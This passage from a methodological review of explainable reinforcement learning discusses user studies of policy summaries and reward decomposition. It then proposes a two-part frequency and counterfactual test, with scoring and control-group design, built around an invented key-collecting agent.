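|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment | 45% | 33% | 25% |
| Coloured grid | 38% | 37% | 20% |

In the HIV task, 78% of people described comparing new cases with similar examples, and only one person described inferring a goal. Examples that suited imitation helped participants significantly more. In the grid, 27% described inferring a goal and 15% described imitation, and the choice of examples made no significant difference. Those who inferred a goal were right 66% of the time, compared with 27% for those who imitated. But people chose their own approach, so those who looked for a goal may have been more careful participants.

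Mismatched examples helped people less in one task, but people still did better than chance there. The evidence that such examples can hurt performance comes from the simulated learners.

The same problem could arise with the invented agent if a summary shows it collecting keys only in the near room. A viewer who infers that the agent's goal is to get the key will expect it to search the far room when the key is there, but it usually circles. A viewer who predicts by matching the situation to a similar example will have none to use. Adding a clip of the agent circling when the key is in the far room would help both viewers, as long as its label states how often this happens.

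### Showing an agent's priorities

Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested reward decomposition, which splits each Q-value into one part for each kind of reward:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

Here c stands for a kind of reward, such as speeding up, changing lanes or driving in the right-hand lane. The network learns each part separately during training, and the agent chooses the action with the highest total. In an invented example, changing lanes has parts of 5 for the lane change, 2 for speed and 1 for the right-hand lane, while staying in the same lane has parts of 1, 2 and 4. The totals are 8 and 7, so the agent changes lanes. The parts show that it gives up some expected reward for the right-hand lane by changing.

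The researchers divided participants into four groups, and each saw a different combination of scene selection and display format. The scenes were chosen either by HIGHLIGHTS or by random sampling of the agent's play, and shown either as videos or as still images with bars for the parts of the Q-values. Participants then judged which of two rewards an agent valued more, or whether it was indifferent. After screening, a driving study had 127 participants and a Pac-Man study had 159.

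Reward decomposition, shown as bars, significantly improved people's judgements in both studies. HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Pac-Man, and only without the bars. Combining HIGHLIGHTS with the bars was not significantly better overall than combining random scenes with the bars, although it may have helped when an agent's preferences were nearly equal. The table shows how often people correctly judged the priorities of one driving agent, which earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes.

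| Scenes | Videos without bars | Images with bars |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 18% | 44% |
| HIGHLIGHTS | 26% | 55% |

The 95% intervals for the two groups with bars overlap (34% to 54% and 41% to 69%), so the extra benefit of HIGHLIGHTS is uncertain. Ratings again did not reflect most of the improvement. In the driving study, confidence and satisfaction did not differ between the groups.

The task suited reward decomposition unusually well, as Septon and colleagues acknowledge, because the bars show the agent's priorities almost directly. In the Pac-Man study, the researchers also used the agents' Q-values to help decide which answers were correct, so the explanation and the correct answers came partly from the same numbers. Reward decomposition would not help with the invented agent, which has only one kind of reward and so would have only one bar per action.

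### A two-part test

Someone who can name an agent's goal may still not know how often the agent fails or why. The following test covers both.

**Part 1 (frequencies).** In 100 new episodes from normal use, how many times will the agent do each of the following: succeed by the short route, detour through the far room, fetch a key from the far room, and circle until the limit?

Part 2 covers changes. How many times in 100 episodes will the agent circle if the door is red but the key is in the near room? How many times will it circle if the key is in the far room but the door is blue?

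Each behaviour needs an exact definition. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) describes a tool for searching videos of agents. When its developers let people describe behaviour freely, people made requests such as "The Frog takes time before jumping on a log," and many were too ambiguous for a program to use. "Circles until the limit" would also need an exact rule, such as staying in the near room for all 50 steps.

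The correct answers should come from new episodes, including some with the changes in Part 2. In the earlier invented example, 14 of 20 episodes with a blue door and a distant key ended in failure, but the true failure rate could be from 48% to 85%. With 400 episodes, the uncertainty would fall to about 5 percentage points either way.

A simple score for each part is the average error in percentage points:

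error = average of | guess − observed percentage |

Suppose the new episodes give 60%, 20%, 5% and 15% for Part 1, and 0% and 70% for Part 2.

| Invented participant | Part 1 guesses | Part 1 error | Part 2 guesses | Part 2 error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blames the red door | 60, 20, 5, 15 | 0 | 75, 0 | 72.5 |
| Blames the distant key but overestimates failures | 45, 15, 5, 35 | 10 | 0, 75 | 2.5 |
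| Gives the same answer to every question in a part | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 17.5 | 50, 50 | 35 |

The participant who blames the door knows the frequencies perfectly but does worse on Part 2 than the participant who answers 50 each time. Averaging the two errors would hide this, so they should stay separate.

If the explanation already reports what happens when the door is blue, Part 2 tests whether people remember it. The analyst can instead ask about a different change, such as hiding a key behind a wall in the near room. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019) took a similar approach with 120 participants, using four prediction tasks in which the chain of causes was one they had already seen but the values were different.

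### What to compare the explanation with

The control group should watch raw video for as long as the other group spends on the explanation, including any time spent learning to read the explanation. At two steps per second, ten minutes of video would show about 55 of the invented episodes, including about eight failures. The program should choose whole episodes at random rather than separate moments.

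People who watch 55 episodes may estimate the frequencies well. But they would never see a red door with a near key or a blue door with a distant one, so they would have to guess in Part 2. An explanation based on re-runs should therefore beat the video mainly in Part 2. If it doesn't, people probably haven't understood the result of the re-runs.

A further group that receives no explanation would show how well people do by guessing or by using what they know about similar games. Gyevnar and Towers recommend such a baseline. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) used one to test whether people could identify the causes of an agent's failures. In that study, 37 people received explanations and 33 received none. In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which had 81 participants, the baseline group saw the correct answers but no explanation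 of them.

Groups of this size can detect only fairly large effects. Baer and colleagues calculated that 50 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 8.6 percentage points if scores had a standard deviation of 17.3 points. The actual standard deviation in their group with fully correct highlighting was 23.7 points. If scores in both groups varied that much, the difference would have to be about 12 points to have the same chance of being detected. A small pilot study would give a better estimate of the spread and expose confusing questions.
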